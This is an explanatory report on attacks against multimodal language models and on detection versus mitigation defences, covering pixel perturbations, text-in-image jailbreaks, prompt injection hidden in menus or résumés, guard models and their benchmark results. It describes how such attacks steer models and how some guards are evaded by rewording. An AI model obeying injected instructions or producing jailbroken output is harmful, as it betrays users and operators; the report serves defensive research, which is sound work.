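# Detecting Attacks versus Mitigating Them: Two Ways to Defend Multimodal Large Language Models

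## What attacks does a multimodal model face?

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes images, audio or video as input as well as text. Researchers often call one that takes only images and text a vision-language model. Each kind of input gives attackers another place to put an adversarial input, which is one built to make the model do something its operator or user does not want. Defenders can try to recognise the attack, usually to block it (detection), or they can change the input, the prompt or the answer so that the attack fails and the user still gets an answer (mitigation). Which strategy suits a case depends on the form of the attack, the attacker's goal and how much the attacker knows.

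### How a picture reaches the language model

A language model computes on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and looks up a vector for each. A multimodal model must also convert images into vectors of the same kind. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design. A vision encoder $\mathcal{E}_v$ turns the image $I$ into a sequence of feature vectors, $X = \mathcal{E}_v(I)$. A projector $\mathcal{P}$, also called a connector, maps them into the language model's vector space, $Z = \mathcal{P}(X)$. The language model then takes $Z$ together with the text and writes an answer.

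Developers rarely build all of this from scratch. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers of open models at that time took a pretrained language model and vision encoder and trained the projection between them. One such encoder was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. The combined model inherits any weakness in its encoder.

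According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 vectors, and a linear projection fits them to the width of the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a small neural network to compress each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token, so a larger image yields more tokens. In both designs, the image becomes a sequence of vectors alongside the vectors of the words. Markers may show where the image starts and stops, but the same network processes both kinds of vector.

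An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by an amount too small to notice, but can only change a text token by replacing it with a different one. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists this as the advantage of images for the attacker, since images form a continuous domain and gradient-based methods therefore apply directly. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether slightly more or less brightness would bring the model's output closer to the one the attacker wants. A colour image at Gemma 3's resolution also gives the attacker about 2.4 million numbers to adjust, while the text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested could alter at most 30 tokens.

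Those text attacks did poorly against models with safety training. On Vicuna, a chat model with such training, the better of two automatic methods succeeded in 6 to 8% of attempts, depending on where the attacker's tokens appeared in the conversation. But altered images easily drew harmful output from the multimodal models in the same study. Carlini and colleagues also tested the automatic methods on cases where brute force could find an adversarial text, and the methods still missed it. The low success rates therefore reflect the difficulty of searching among discrete tokens rather than the safety of text. The team conjectured that better search would give attackers the same control over text as over images.

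Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, compared image and text inputs more directly. Adding random noise to the image shifted the model's output probabilities more than replacing words with synonyms did. They also derived an inequality in which an image can move a shorter distance than text before the output may change. I would not rely heavily on either result, because the experiment compares one mild kind of text edit with one kind of noise, and the inequality compares a distance in pixel values with a distance in word substitutions.

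### The forms an attack takes

A perturbation-based attack makes small computed changes to pixels or sound. A person looks at a photograph of a cat on a sofa and sees a cat on a sofa; the model receives almost the same photograph and describes a dog. Researchers limit how far the altered input $x_{\text{adv}}$ may stray from the original $x$ by setting a perturbation budget $\epsilon$:

$$\|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

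The subscript $p$ sets how the change is measured. With $p = \infty$, the common choice for images, the measure is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 then lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With $p = 0$, the budget limits how many values change but not by how much, which is closer to putting a sticker on the picture.

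*StructBreak* (2026) notes that such perturbations often transfer poorly from one model to another, and that routine processing such as image compression can disrupt them.

In a structure-based attack, the attacker turns content into a picture, either by drawing it as text or by generating an image of it. *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguished jailbreaks of this kind from those that disturb an image's pixels. For a harmless example, someone could tape a note reading "teapot" to a coffee mug and ask a model what the object is. If the model answers "teapot", the attack has worked. A tool that removes faint noise would leave the note legible. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced this kind of error inside CLIP to particular attention heads, components in the later half of the encoder that carry written text into its summary of the image.

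Jailbreaks that put a request in an image still work, but the simplest kind, plain text in a picture, has become less effective. *StructBreak* reports that its success drops sharply on frontier models such as GPT-5, as models read images more reliably and developers add specific defences. The same paper presents an attack that places the request inside a complicated diagram and relies on the complexity of the reasoning rather than on hidden text or pixel noise.

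A structure-based attack can also split its meaning between the picture and the words. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example from content moderation, in which the sentence "love the way you smell today" appears over a picture of a skunk. Neither the sentence nor the picture is insulting alone, but the combination is. Replacing the skunk with roses removes the insult. The dataset deliberately includes such replacements so that a classifier looking at only the text or only the image will do badly. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fused risk" for attacks that likewise combine benign parts into something harmful. Separate text and image filters can both work as intended and still let such an attack through.

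Audio and video attacks fit the same scheme. Speech attacks, like image attacks, adjust a continuous signal (*Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, 2026). In *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the budget for changes to sound with the same formula as for images. A faint computed signal added to a recording of rain might make a model transcribe a sentence nobody spoke. An attacker can also speak a harmful request openly, and changing the accent or language may be enough to get it past safety training done mostly on text. In a video, an attacker can spread harmful content over many frames or alter only a few.

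Attacks through audio and video have been studied much less than attacks through still images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involve images or video, 9 involve audio and only 4 specifically target video. Most of what researchers know about defending MLLMs concerns still images.

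### What the attacker wants

Attacks that take the same form can have different purposes. In their 2025 experiments, Wang and colleagues used one kind of image perturbation to make models produce forbidden content, follow an attacker's instructions or describe things that were not there. The perturbation pushes the model toward whatever output the attacker has chosen, so the type of attack depends on that output.

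In a jailbreak, the attacker, usually the user, gets a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Carlini and colleagues point out that a malicious user doesn't need to be stealthy, because no honest person is looking at the image. A tight perturbation budget, which limits how much the image can be changed, is therefore more an experimental convention than a constraint on the attacker.

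In prompt injection, which some papers call hijacking, a third party hides instructions in outside content that an honest user asks the model to process, such as a web page to summarise or email to sort. These instructions redirect the model from the user's task. As a harmless example, an attacker could add a line of small print to a restaurant menu with an instruction to answer every question by recommending the soup. The attacker may well need to keep the change inconspicuous, because the user might see the menu too.

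An attacker may also just want the model to answer an innocent question incorrectly. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) studies small image perturbations that make a model describe a picture incorrectly. The user's request is harmless, and the output may not look suspicious, as when a model misreads a road sign.

These purposes call for different responses. If a user is trying to extract forbidden content, a refusal may be right, since the request has no legitimate part to answer. But the people with the menu and the road sign need to know what those actually say. Blocking the input prevents a false answer without giving them the true one, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service may still succeed.

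Attackers have other aims, such as extracting private data or running up computing costs, and some corrupt a model during training. The defences discussed here deal mainly with inputs to a trained model.

### What the attacker knows

NIST sorts attackers by their knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the architecture and the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and may only be able to send queries and see the replies. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters.

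Grey-box access deserves attention in MLLMs because a company may keep its language model secret but use a vision encoder that anyone can download. Li and colleagues count this among the main changes from single-modality systems, since an attack on the encoder alone can mislead everything downstream. Jain and colleagues describe how researchers computed perturbations on substitute encoders and used them to make Google's commercial chatbot, Bard, describe images incorrectly. Of the 65 studies in Jain and colleagues' table, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, while the other 9 mixed several levels.

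An adaptive attacker knows the model's defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Suppose a service compresses every image before the model receives it. Compression may destroy the perturbation if the attacker ignored this step, whereas an adaptive attacker looks from the start for a perturbation that survives it. NIST includes adaptive attacks in its general notion of white-box attacks, and states explicitly that the attacker knows the mitigations. The separate terms are still useful because an experimenter can give an attacker every parameter of the model and then run the attack as though no defence existed.

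A static evaluation, the opposite of an adaptive test, uses a fixed set of attacks designed without regard to the defence. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they measure protection only against attacks that already exist. Li and colleagues complain that many defences for MLLMs have been tested only this way.

### How researchers measure success

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but studies judge success differently. In their 2025 study, Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o check outputs against a criterion for each task, while Carlini and colleagues searched the output for words from a list. Success rates from different papers may therefore not measure the same thing. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found no consensus even on what robustness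 means for these models.

An attack's success rate should also be compared with a baseline. On a standard set of harmful requests, Wang and colleagues got the open model Qwen2-VL to comply in 1.73% of cases with unaltered images and in 99.23% with images altered within a budget of 4/255. For LLaVA, another open model, the figures were 42.77% and 97.12%, so the attack made less difference because LLaVA already complied with over two-fifths of the requests. These were white-box attacks on undefended models, so they show how often an attacker can succeed under very favorable conditions. A related measure, the modality gap in *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), subtracts the success rate of a text prompt from that of the same prompt drawn as an image. A negative gap means that the typed prompt works better.

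Detectors need measures of their own. Suppose a detector examines 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 5%. The attack success rate is a separate measure, the share of all attacks that achieve their goal. If the service blocks everything flagged, 10 of every 100 attacks get past the detector, and if 6 of those achieve their goal, the attack success rate is 6%.

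If only one input in a thousand in ordinary traffic is an attack, the same detector, with its five per cent false-alarm rate, will raise about 55 false alarms for every attack it catches.

Most detectors give each input a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an input counts as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is called the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Kiela and colleagues recommended it as the main metric for hateful memes. Because the AUROC includes thresholds that no operator would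 use, a service that can tolerate one false alarm in a thousand should check how many attacks the detector catches at that false positive rate.

Utility is how well the defended system still does its ordinary work on harmless inputs. A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero for jailbreaks, but no utility. With a detector, much of the lost utility appears in the table as the 50 harmless inputs it flagged. A mitigation may flag nothing and still reduce utility if the model misreads a blurred chart or gives a vaguer answer. Finding that loss requires testing the quality of the answers.

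## What separates detecting an attack from mitigating it?

A detector reports whether it has found an attack, while a mitigation method produces an answer to the user's request. Most of the practical differences between the two strategies follow from this. Surveys draw the line between them in different places, and a few well-known defences are classed as detection in some surveys and mitigation in others.

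### What each one returns

*JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector as a function of the prompt $P$ and the model's response $R$. The function returns 1 if $P$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}_a$, the set of attack prompts, and 0 otherwise. For a multimodal model, $P$ includes the image. A detector that runs before the model can use only $P$. Some detectors also use the model's internal state, meaning the numbers it computes while processing the input.

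A 1 protects nobody until something happens as a result, so a detector also needs a rule for what follows a yes. The usual rule is to block. Let $d(x)$ be the detector's output on an input $x$, $M$ the model and $\rho$ a fixed refusal message. The defended system is then

$$S_{\text{det}}(x)=\begin{cases}M(x) & \text{if } d(x)=0\\ \rho & \text{if } d(x)=1\end{cases}$$

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, runs every detector this way. Other rules are possible. *LongPIBench* (2026) mentions recovery and forensic analysis after a detector has found a contaminated document, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers save blocked prompts for safety training.

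A mitigation can be written as

$$S_{\text{mit}}(x)=g\big(M'(f(x))\big)$$

where $f$ changes the input or the prompt, $M'$ is the model after any retraining or steering, and $g$ changes the response. Many mitigations use only one of the three and leave the rest alone.

On a harmless input, the detector should return 0, and the user gets exactly what the undefended model would have written. A mitigation is usually applied to harmless inputs too, because it has no step that identifies them. The defended model's answers to these inputs should be as good as the undefended model's.

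When given an attack, a detector should return 1, while a mitigation should return the answer the user would have received without the attack. For the menu whose small print promotes the soup, a detector succeeds by blocking the menu, while a mitigation succeeds by telling the diner what is on it. A jailbreak usually has no such answer to recover, so a refusal counts as success for either strategy. Detection and mitigation are therefore easy to distinguish for prompt injection and misread images, but much harder for jailbreaks. This difference between attacks accounts for much of the disagreement between surveys.

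*BASIS* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, points out that a hardened prompt gives no signal when it fails. A detector also gives no signal when it misses an attack. Its advantage is that when it catches one, the operator learns that someone is trying. A mitigation may stop every attack without the operator learning that any occurred.

Detection also requires deciding which prompts belong in $\mathcal{P}_a$. Zhang and colleagues admit only prompts that succeed, and they checked every attack in their data against the target model. The set therefore depends on the model. If a more robust model is placed behind the same detector, some of the same prompts no longer belong in $\mathcal{P}_a$. *BASIS* likewise separates detecting that an injection is present from predicting that the model would follow it. If a web page contains an injected instruction that the model would ignore, a typical detector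 correctly flags the page, but the user loses a good summary. *BASIS* predicts the breach to avoid such refusals. Mitigation hardly requires deciding what counts as an attack, because testers judge only the answer.

These differences also affect how defenses are measured. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) scores mitigations by attack success and lost performance on the user's task, but scores detectors by their miss and false alarm rates. On one task, a detector that looks for improbable text missed 77% of the attacks, but that figure alone doesn't give an attack success rate. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the final response in every case, counting the rejection message as the response when a detector flags an input.

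### Where the surveys draw the line

In *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) call detection defences discriminative and mitigation defences transformative. A discriminative defence assigns a binary label, while a transformative defence influences generation so that the model gives a safe response even to a malicious input. Of the 48 entries in their table, 8 are discriminative and 40 are transformative. Most of the transformative defences protect image generators, often through retraining that removes a concept from the model. Among defences for models that take images and text as input and produce text, 4 are discriminative and 14 are transformative.

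By contrast, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of models that act through tools, includes more detection studies (12) than studies that only mitigate (5). Neither count is strong evidence of which strategy researchers prefer, since each depends on which studies the survey included.

Liu and colleagues say that discriminative defences leave the model's generative abilities unaffected because they operate outside the generation pipeline. They also criticise these defences for often flagging harmless inputs. Both statements are correct, but the first is about $M$ and the second is about $S_{\text{det}}$, which is what a user is dealing with when a harmless photograph is blocked.

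In *SoK*, which systematises 272 studies of prompt security, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish detection, which "non-invasively flags" compromised inputs, outputs or internal states, from mitigation, which "actively intervenes to neutralize risks while preserving utility". Preserving utility is better treated as a measure of a mitigation's success than as part of its definition, because otherwise a defence that ruined the model's answers would not count as mitigation. Hong and colleagues label one of their own filters a mitigation although, by their account, it does considerable damage to ordinary answers.

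Their scheme also lets labels overlap, and three of the nine defences they implemented carry both detection and mitigation labels. Some of the single labels are open to dispute. Their input filter is labelled only as detection, yet in some cases it changes the input by replacing listed words with a placeholder before sending the prompt to the model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and the original perplexity filter detects attacks by flagging improbable prompts. The version that Hong and colleagues tested instead generates five candidate answers, returns the most probable one if it clears a threshold, and otherwise refuses. They label this version mitigation, which is correct under the definitions above.

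Writers on prompt injection mostly say "prevention" where this report says "mitigation". *DataSentinel* (2025) defines the terms most strictly. Prevention makes the model perform the user's task despite the injected prompt, so a refusal does not count, and detection decides whether the data is contaminated. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two words to jailbreaks more loosely. Prevention covers any processing of inputs, outputs or model internals that reduces an attack's effect, while detection means monitoring inputs and outputs to identify malicious behaviour and respond to it. Liao, Chen and colleagues therefore class AutoDefense, in which several language models jointly judge an answer and either release or refuse it, as detection, whereas Hong and colleagues class output filters that rely on several models as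 mitigation.

Other schemes do not follow this distinction. *LongPIBench* counts restricting a model's actions through security policies as prevention, although such policies neither label the input nor repair the answer. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) divides defences for language models into prompt-level, model-level and detection-based. The first two classes describe where a defence acts, while the third describes what it does. Jain and colleagues sort defences by layer of the system. Their input and perception layer includes both feature squeezing, which detects an attack by comparing the model's predictions before and after crudely simplifying the image, and vision encoders trained to withstand perturbations. An engineer can use this scheme to decide where to install a defence, but not to tell whether the user will get an answer.

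### Tampering and harmful content

Detecting an attack can mean looking for signs of tampering or looking for harmful content. Tampering means that someone has altered an input to steer the model, for example by adding computed noise to a photograph or planting an instruction in a document. Harmful content is material that breaks a policy, wherever it came from. The two often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

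Zhang and colleagues give an example of tampering without harmful content. A company uses a language model to screen job applications, and an applicant hides an instruction in a résumé that makes the model reply "Hire him" whatever else the résumé contains. They note that Azure's commercial content detector cannot identify such injections, because the prompts contain nothing harmful. *AgentWatcher* (2026) makes the same criticism of general-purpose guardrails. The same is possible with images. The perturbed cat image that a model describes as a dog has been tampered with, but a description of a dog on a sofa is harmless.

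An image can contain harmful content without having been tampered with. Suppose someone photographs a propaganda poster in a museum and asks a model to write new slogans in the same spirit. A detector of adversarial noise correctly finds nothing, because the photo is unaltered. Structure-based jailbreaks exploit the same gap, which is why purification is much less effective against them, as Wang and colleagues note in *AdaShield*. Similarly, in text, Liao and colleagues report that perplexity checks work against the odd-looking strings that automatic search produces but do poorly against jailbreaks that people write by hand, presumably because those read like ordinary prose.

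Neither property is enough to make an input an attack. A historian who wants the poster translated supplies harmful content with no bad intent, and sharpening a photograph on a phone harmlessly alters its pixels. An attack can also lack both properties. Geng and colleagues found that when the attacker's goal coincides with the user's question, prompt injection can reduce to disinformation, and many defences stop working. For example, when the diner asks which dish is best, the small print could say that critics prefer the soup, without giving the model any instruction. A detector would need to know something about the soup to recognise that claim as false.

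Mitigations also differ in whether they target tampering or harmful content. Purification targets tampering. A prompt that warns the model about harmful content doesn't help with a perturbed road sign, because the sign has been tampered with but contains nothing harmful.

### Defences that fit both descriptions

Smoothing has collected the most contradictory labels. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes $N$ copies $Q_1,\dots,Q_N$ of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. A function $\mathrm{JB}$ returns 1 if an answer looks jailbroken and 0 if it does not. The system then takes a vote:

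$$V=\mathbb{I}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{JB}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_j)\big)>\gamma\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a threshold. The system returns one of the answers that agree with $V$. For example, if three of ten copies produce jailbroken answers and the threshold is one half, $V$ is 0 and the system returns one of the other seven answers.

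Zhang and colleagues class SmoothLLM as detection, Hong and colleagues as mitigation, and Liao and colleagues as prevention. Its inventors, Robey and colleagues (2025), write in the abstract of the journal version both that the algorithm is "designed to mitigate" jailbreaks and that it combines the results "to detect adversarial inputs".

$V$ separates prompts that the model mostly refuses from prompts that it mostly answers, which is different from separating attacks from ordinary prompts. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method tells blocked attacks from normal answers by searching for refusal phrases. If a user asks about train times, none of the ten answers contains a refusal, so $\mathrm{JB}$ returns 1 every time and $V$ is 1. $V$ is also 1 for a jailbreak that survives the random changes. Anyone using $V$ as a detector would have to treat 0 as the alarm, and would still miss hijacking,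 because Zhang and colleagues observe that the answers in those attacks contain no refusal phrases.

*SmoothLLM* gives the user an answer, so it is a mitigation, even though it takes a vote internally. Variants that alter the copies differently are also mitigations. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses changes that keep a prompt's meaning, because random character edits reduce ordinary performance too much. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024) blanks out a random share of the pixels in each copy of an image. JailGuard, built by Zhang and colleagues, also runs the model on altered copies, but it is a detector because it measures how far the answers diverge and returns a yes or a no.

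The same operation can be used for either detection or mitigation. Liu and colleagues describe CIDER, which denoises an image and checks how much its similarity to the text changes. If the change is too large, the model rejects the request. If a defender skipped that check and passed the denoised image to the model, the denoising would serve as a purifier, which mitigates attacks rather than detecting them.

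A filter that triggers a rewrite is another awkward case. In MLLM-Protector, a detector checks the model's answer, and if it finds harm, a second component called a detoxifier rewrites the answer to be harmless. Liu and colleagues call this transformative, but Zhang and colleagues classify a similar system, which regenerates the answer after a harm detector fires, as detection. In the terms used here, it is a detector that triggers a mitigation when it finds harm. The whole system counts as mitigation because the user gets an answer either way, but if the detector misses a tenth of the harmful answers, that tenth goes out unchanged, however good the detoxifier is. A false alarm does less harm than it would under blocking, because the user loses some quality and not the whole answer.

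The detector is harder to see in a safety prompt. The fixed prompt in *AdaShield* tells the model to examine the image for text or items that suggest harm, to consider image and instruction together, and to answer "I am sorry" if the content is dangerous. It ends by telling the model to carry out the instruction otherwise. Changing only the prompt is mitigation, and Liu and colleagues list it as such. But the new prompt has the model make a yes-or-no judgement and block on a yes, as a detector would. Wang and colleagues found that the defence worked only when the prompt spelled out the reply to give. They added the final line to keep the model from refusing harmless requests, which are the false positives of this defence.

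A safety prompt used this way isn't prevention in *DataSentinel*'s sense, because the model doesn't perform the task. A prompt can instead remind the model to ignore instructions inside a document. If that works, the user gets the summary without anyone having to decide whether the document contained an attack.

A robustly trained encoder mitigates attacks without a detector. Liu and colleagues describe Sim-CLIP, which fine-tunes the vision encoder $\mathcal{E}_v$ on pairs of a clean image $x$ and its perturbed version $x_{\text{adv}}$. Training maximises the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, between $\mathcal{E}_v(x)$ and $\mathcal{E}_v(x_{\text{adv}})$. If training succeeds, the language model receives nearly the same vectors for both images, so the perturbation can do little to mislead it. The deployed system needs no external tool or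 extra pass through the model, and it does not flag attacked inputs.

Both detection and mitigation can therefore work inside or outside the model. NEARSIDE, another entry in the survey by Liu and colleagues, detects attacks from the defended model's hidden states, while an image purifier mitigates them from outside, without changing the model. The table below sorts examples by where they act and what they return. Its last column lists mixed cases, in which an internal yes-or-no decision determines the system's answer.

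| Where the defence acts | Returns a yes or a no | Returns an answer | Returns an answer that depends on a yes or a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or prompt | Perplexity check on the prompt | Image purifier; reminder to ignore embedded instructions | *AdaShield* safety prompt |
| Vision encoder | CIDER, which compares similarity before and after denoising | Sim-CLIP, a robustly trained encoder | |
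| Language model | NEARSIDE, which reads hidden states | ASTRA, which steers the model away from adversarial features | |
| Output | Content classifier applied to the answer | CoCA, which strengthens a safety prompt's effect on word choice | MLLM-Protector, which rewrites answers found harmful |
| Several altered copies of the input | JailGuard, which measures how far the answers diverge | | *SmoothLLM*, which votes and returns an answer from the winning side |

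## How do external tools detect an attack in the input or the output?

An external detector needs no access to the weights or internal state of the model it protects, so an operator can use the same detector with an open or a commercial model. It has to find the attack in the image, the text or the answer. Guard models check for content that breaks a policy. Other tools check for tampering, either by testing whether the image and text agree or by measuring the pixels. Because harmful content and tampering can occur separately, each of these tools misses some attacks even when it works as designed.

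### How developers build a guard model

A guard model is a separate model that developers train to label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe under a written policy. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta fine-tuned its Llama 3.2-Vision model to classify prompts that contain an image, and the text answers to them, under a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Another early guard, LlavaGuard, was trained on about 5,500 human-annotated examples covering nine categories of risk and explains its verdicts, according to *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026). Meta's later Llama Guard 4, a baseline in *Protect* (2025), has 12 billion parameters, accepts several images at once and uses the MLCommons hazards.

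A fixed list suits some services badly. A discussion of malware may be routine in a tool for security researchers and out of place in a mental health app. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, therefore let the operator write the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Their guard, which has 3 billion parameters, reads an instruction about how strict to be, then the question, then the content. It computes a score $z$ for each of the two possible answers and turns the pair into a number between 0 and 1:

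$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Content with $s$ above 0.5 counts as a violation. The team trained the guard on about 54.1 million examples, but only 4.5 million came from its image data because public collections of unsafe images are few and small. Many examples pair the same content with different questions. For example, a text that encourages arson gets a "yes" to a question about violence and a "no" to one about a related category, so the guard has to learn to answer the specific question rather than flag anything alarming.

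Other recent guards write out their reasoning before the verdict. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, had larger models write explanations for 181,000 labelled examples of text, images, video and audio, and trained their guard to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on examples where the guard's repeated attempts disagreed, with the reward

$$R=\mathbb{I}_{\text{fmt}}\,(R_{\text{acc}}-R_{\text{con}})$$

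$\mathbb{I}_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{acc}}$ gives half a point for correctly labelling the user's prompt and half for correctly labelling the model's response. $R_{\text{con}}$ penalizes long reasoning, but only when both labels are right, so the guard can still reason at length about hard cases.

An operator can run a guard on the prompt, on the answer or on both. A guard on the prompt stops an attack before the model spends any computation on it. A guard on the answer judges what the attack produced, so it can catch forbidden text even when the perturbation in the image was too faint to notice. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) adds a third place to check, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

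A guard model can't detect an attack from the input or the output if neither breaks its policy, as with the perturbed cat photograph or the small print on the menu. Guard models are therefore a poor choice against misread images and many prompt injections.

### How well guard models work

Papers on guard models mostly report F1, which combines recall (the true positive rate) with precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe:

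$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 depends on the mix of test cases as well as the detector. A guard that catches 90 of 100 attacks and flags 5% of harmless inputs has an F1 of 92% on a test with 100 harmless inputs and 75% on a test with 1,000. An operator who wants to know how many users the guard will wrongly block needs the false positive rate, which many papers leave out.

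On three image benchmarks, Calvi and colleagues report an average F1 of 83.8% for Shieldstral. The runner-up, at 77.6%, came from *OmniGuard* (2025), which introduced a family of guards that reason about text, images, video and audio. For the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-Omni, Zhu and colleagues report 92.42% on image benchmarks, against 38.76% for Llama Guard 4. That gap probably overstates their guard's advantage, since four of the five image benchmarks come from datasets that also supplied its training examples. But *ProGuard* (2025) found a similar drop for Llama Guard on images and attributed it to the lack of any explicit treatment of image-specific risks.

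The ranking changes when the test includes images paired with text. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shieldstral had an F1 of 74.45% on images alone, close to the 76.94% of the smaller GuardReasoner-Omni (3 billion parameters). On image-text pairs, Shieldstral scored 51.82% and GuardReasoner-Omni 96.78%. Shieldstral's training data probably contributed to this gap, because it labels a pair as unsafe only if the image or the text is unsafe by itself. Pairs that are harmful only in combination, like the skunk meme, would therefore be labelled safe.

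Jiang and colleagues designed their own guard, PerceptGuard, with such cases in mind. During training it estimates a risk $r_i$ for each part of the input and a risk $r_J$ for the whole. When the parts are harmless but the combination is not, training adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{composed}}=\max\{0,\; m+\max_i r_i-r_J\},\qquad m=0.2$$

If the guard rates the caption 0.10 and the skunk 0.05, it must rate the meme at least 0.30 to avoid the penalty. A second penalty covers the opposite problem, in which harmless material distracts the guard from a harmful part. Jiang and colleagues measured this effect by keeping one harmful component fixed and adding harmless images, sound or video around it. Recall fell from 73% to 56% for GuardReasoner-Omni and from 79% to 60% for Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model used as a guard.

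PerceptGuard caught 86.06% of the team's 11,024 attacks, and GuardReasoner-Omni caught 71.50%. The attacks target systems that generate video with sound, though the guards check only the inputs. PerceptGuard had the advantage of being trained on the same categories of attack that the benchmark uses. Its false positive rate is more persuasive than its detection rate, because a guard can easily catch more attacks by flagging more of everything. PerceptGuard flagged 8.55% of 550 harmless inputs, compared with 10.18% for Qwen3-Omni and 24.00% for GuardReasoner-Omni.

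*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, testing 15 guards and general-purpose models on data from 37 sources. The table gives results for three dedicated guards and two general-purpose models prompted to judge safety. FigStep puts a forbidden request in an image as text. MML also encodes the request, for example by swapping words or flipping the picture. SIUO pairs a safe image with a safe text that together form an unsafe request. The last two columns give false positive rates, first on ordinary questions about images and then on harmless images paired with wording typical of jailbreaks.

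| Guard or model | FigStep caught | MML caught | SIUO caught | Ordinary questions flagged | Jailbreak-like wording flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OmniGuard-7B | 77% | 9% | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 95% | 67% | 73% | 21% | 74% |
| MultiGuard | 100% | 100% | 51% | 0% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 93% | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 90% | 95% | 58% | 1% | 25% |

MultiGuard, a small classifier that works on another model's internal representations, has nearly perfect results except in the last column. FigStep and similar attacks use stock phrases, such as a request to fill in a numbered list shown in the image. MultiGuard flags harmless pictures that come with those phrases, and it flagged 79% of image queries after the testers had blanked out the harmful content. It seems to have learned to recognize the wording of jailbreak prompts. An attacker could evade it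 by rewording the request, and it would flag an honest user who asks for help filling in a numbered list.

OmniGuard, by contrast, rarely flags harmless requests, but it misses over 90% of the attacks that encode the request or split it between image and text. None of the five does well on every measure. The general models come closest, which suggests that recognising these attacks takes broad understanding as well as safety training. More safety training can also increase false alarms. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni as a guard, its recall on MML rose from 21% to 63%, but its false positive rate on jailbreak-like wording rose from 25% to 47%.

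A guard that reads only text cannot detect an attack written in an image. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested the same requests as typed prompts and as text in images. Two text-only guards blocked 100% and 81% of the typed requests but none of those in images, while a multimodal guard blocked 99 of 100 in both forms. A text-only guard can still look effective if the model behind it refuses the requests. In the same experiment, one system with a text-only guard refused 91 of 100 requests in images, but all 91 refusals came from the model.

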